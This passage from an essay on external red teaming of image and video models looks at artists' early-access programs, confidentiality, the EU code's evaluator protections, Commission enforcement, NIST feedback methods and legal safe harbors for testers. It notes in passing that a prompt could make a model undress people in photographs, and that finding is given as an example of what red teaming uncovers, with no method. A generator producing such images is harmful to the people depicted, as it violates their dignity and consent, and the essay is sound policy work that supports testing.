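Pendse and colleagues note that organizations encourage or require red teamers to keep the vulnerabilities they find confidential. Labs have two main reasons for this. The first, given by Ahmad and colleagues, is that publishing a new way around a safeguard can help people misuse the model before the lab fixes the problem. The second is that testers see unreleased features that competitors would like to know about. Ahmad and colleagues mention that concerns about intellectual property sometimes lead OpenAI to keep testing inside the company.

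The safety reason for secrecy is convincing for a prompt that reliably undresses people in photographs. It is much weaker for a stereotype, because telling the public that a model draws every lawyer as a white man doesn't help anyone attack it. Both reasons also weaken once the lab has fixed a fault and released the product, because there is usually little left to protect except the lab's reputation. If the fault is hard to fix, a tester could still warn the public about it without publishing the prompt.

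### A dispute about talking to evaluators

Labs can also come into conflict with their own staff over contact with outside evaluators. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press report by Chan (2026), *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told he had been dismissed for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident. He said that talking to METR was his job. In their letter, the researchers said that Balesni had removed sensitive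 details from materials before sharing them.

OpenAI didn't give a more specific reason, so outsiders can't tell whether the three researchers broke a reasonable rule. They were employees, and the dispute had nothing to do with artists. But even evaluators the lab invites depend on staff who feel able to answer their questions.

### What counts under the EU code

Whether a lab can present an artists' program as evidence of safety testing depends partly on the rules it is trying to satisfy. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice, sets out one way to comply. The experts who led its drafting assumed that these obligations would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, so a company that makes only a video generator might not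 be among them.

Companies that sign the chapter agree to have independent external evaluators, as well as their own staff, test their models. They can skip the external testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified. Evaluators need expertise in the particular risk, experience of running technical tests and good information security.

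An artists' program would not meet this standard. Few illustrators have run technical evaluations, and the code focuses on different harms. Every signatory must examine four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control over AI, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A filmmaker might contribute something on manipulation, but a finding such as a detective with an unbuttoned shirt fits none of these categories.

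The program could still have a lesser role under the code, which accepts interviews with laypeople, surveys and community consultations as background research on a risk, and user feedback as a way to monitor a model after release. The code also gives staged access, such as starting with vetted users, as an example of a safety measure, so a lab could more easily present early access as a safeguard than as an independent test.

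The code gives evaluators several protections that Sora's artists, by their own account, didn't have:

- **Privacy:** The company may not store or analyze an external evaluator's prompts and outputs without permission. In artists' programs, those logs are often what the lab learns most from.
- **Publication:** Evaluators keep control over publishing their findings, as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow.
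- **Retaliation:** After release, the company may not punish approved evaluators who follow its disclosure rules, and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

Access is harder to define. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators often get too little access, information and time, and that the code doesn't specify what "appropriate" access means. The code does suggest that at least 20 business days is enough for most evaluations, and that testers may need the model version with the fewest safeguards. But it qualifies the deeper kinds of access with "as appropriate", so the company can argue over what is appropriate.

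### When the Commission does the testing

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to investigate for itself. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can demand information and access to a model, require a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

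The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets criteria for judging the independence of experts who evaluate AI models. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI company. It must also consider the expert's contracts with the company under evaluation, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. The expert has to declare any interests, and the company can object to the choice.

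The Commission can ask for as much access as the company's own employees have, and can make the company turn off logging so that the company doesn't see what the evaluators try. The Commission would then make most of the decisions that a lab makes in ordinary red teaming. Its experts still have to protect business secrets, so the public may not see everything they find.

A creative program run by a lab would not count as an evaluation of this kind. An artist who had recently tested a model under contract would have to disclose that before helping the Commission. The contract would weaken the artist's claim to be independent, though the regulation doesn't automatically disqualify artists for such contracts.

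Artists can approach the Commission in other ways. Its notice *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes one tool that anybody can use to report a suspected breach of the Act, and another for whistleblowers who work with AI companies. It isn't clear whether an unpaid tester counts as working with a company. Many of the faults artists find, such as stereotypes, might not breach the Act.

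### NIST's broader view

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) discusses three kinds of structured public feedback in its generative AI profile, published in 2024 as voluntary guidance. The first is participatory engagement, which includes focus groups, surveys and small user studies. The second is field testing, which examines how people use a system in realistic conditions, and the third is red teaming.

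An artists' program could count as participatory engagement or field testing if the lab collected feedback systematically and looked for risks as well as preferences. The DALL·E 3 trial comes fairly close to field testing because OpenAI searched real users' requests for particular harms. The Sora program fits participatory engagement less well, since artists had no duty to report anything. The profile also recommends informed consent and compensation for participants, and the Sora artists' complaint about unpaid work suggests that their program fell short on compensation.

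NIST later tried model testing, red teaming and field testing side by side in a pilot called ARIA 0.1, which supports the idea that the methods complement each other. But following NIST's guidance doesn't certify a model as safe, so a lab that called its artists field testers would be claiming only that it had used a recognized method.

### Legal safe harbors

Researchers who test a product for harm without a lab's invitation may break its terms of service. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that leading companies' terms prohibited independent testing for most types of sensitive flaws. Companies had also suspended researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. Midjourney had banned one of the paper's coauthors, the film concept artist Reid Southen, while he was testing whether its image generator reproduced frames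 from well-known films.

The paper proposes two protections. A legal safe harbor is a company's promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbor is a promise not to suspend their accounts. Researchers need both, since a promise not to sue is of little use if they lose access.

People who want to make abusive images could claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities or nonprofits vouch for researchers, or giving suspended researchers a clear way to appeal. Vouching would keep out more impostors, but it would favor academics over artists like Southen, who may have no institution to vouch for them. An appeals process would be fairer to independent artists, although they would have no access while they waited.

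The lack of protection may also affect which faults researchers study. Longpre et al. report from informal discussions with colleagues that people may choose to study text rather than more disturbing visual material because they fear the consequences. If so, image and video models get less outside scrutiny than they need. The same discussions gave a "strong impression" that knowing OpenAI employees helped people get into its research programs. A safe harbor is supposed to make this kind of favoritism less important.

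Labs have adopted parts of the idea:

- **Security research:** An essay with the same title from the Knight First Amendment Institute notes that OpenAI, Google and Meta paid for reports of security flaws and offered some legal protection. That protection didn't extend to research on harms such as bias. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the sole right to decide who was acting in good faith.
- **Full protection:** Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a summary of the 2024 proposal, reports that none of the seven developers examined offered comprehensive protection.
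- **A standard framework:** In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that connects businesses with security researchers, published a safe harbor for AI testing. Organizations that adopt it promise not to take legal action and to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service. The announcement doesn't name any AI lab that has adopted it. It mentions Anthropic, but only as a HackerOne customer.
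- **The EU code:** OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. Its ban on retaliation works like a safe harbor, but only for evaluators the company has accepted.

None of this would free an artist from a confidentiality agreement about an unreleased model. After the release, a safe harbor could help the artist repeat the test on the public version and publish the result like any other researcher. If the fault had disappeared, the artist would have nothing new to show, but the public would no longer be at risk from it.

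### Should artists be paid and free to publish?

Payment and a right to publish would address two of the Sora artists' main complaints. If artists had a right to publish, outsiders could see unfavorable findings and would have more reason to believe favorable ones, because the artists would have been free to complain. The main reason to pay artists is that they would be more likely to do laborious testing, such as spending an afternoon repeating a prompt forty times.

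One argument against making these programs more independent is that labs don't have to give artists access at all. If early access brought expenses and bad publicity, a lab could test with its own staff instead, or invite fewer artists and choose the most enthusiastic. Critical artists would probably lose their places first. The program would then look more independent but find fewer harms.

Cost is the weaker part of that reply. At the hourly rate DeepMind paid Dramatron's testers, hiring 300 artists for 20 hours of careful testing each would cost £600,000, which is not much for a company that can afford to train a leading video model. DeepMind also published those testers' criticisms, but Dramatron was a research project, and DeepMind's own researchers wrote the paper. A company about to launch a product has more to lose from criticism and less control over what a filmmaker with a large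 following says.

Contracted red teaming shows that payment doesn't guarantee independence, because a lab that pays for each project can stop hiring people who cause trouble. Paying artists a fixed fee regardless of what they find would help. It would help more if an arts organization chose the artists and handled the money, because the lab would then have less control over selection, which can bias the findings even when artists have a right to publish.

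The fear of bad headlines is more serious, but it justifies delaying publication better than banning it. The EU code limits the delay to 30 business days, or about six weeks. Under that limit, an artist who reported a fault in the first seven of Sora's nine months of early access could have published it before the release. A finding from the three weeks between Genie 4's announcement and its release would have come out after the launch, when the lab had had time to respond.

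A lab could also set different rules for descriptions of harm and for finished work. It could control the release of videos until launch, when they are most valuable as publicity, and still let an artist write that the model kept undressing a character in a hospital scene.
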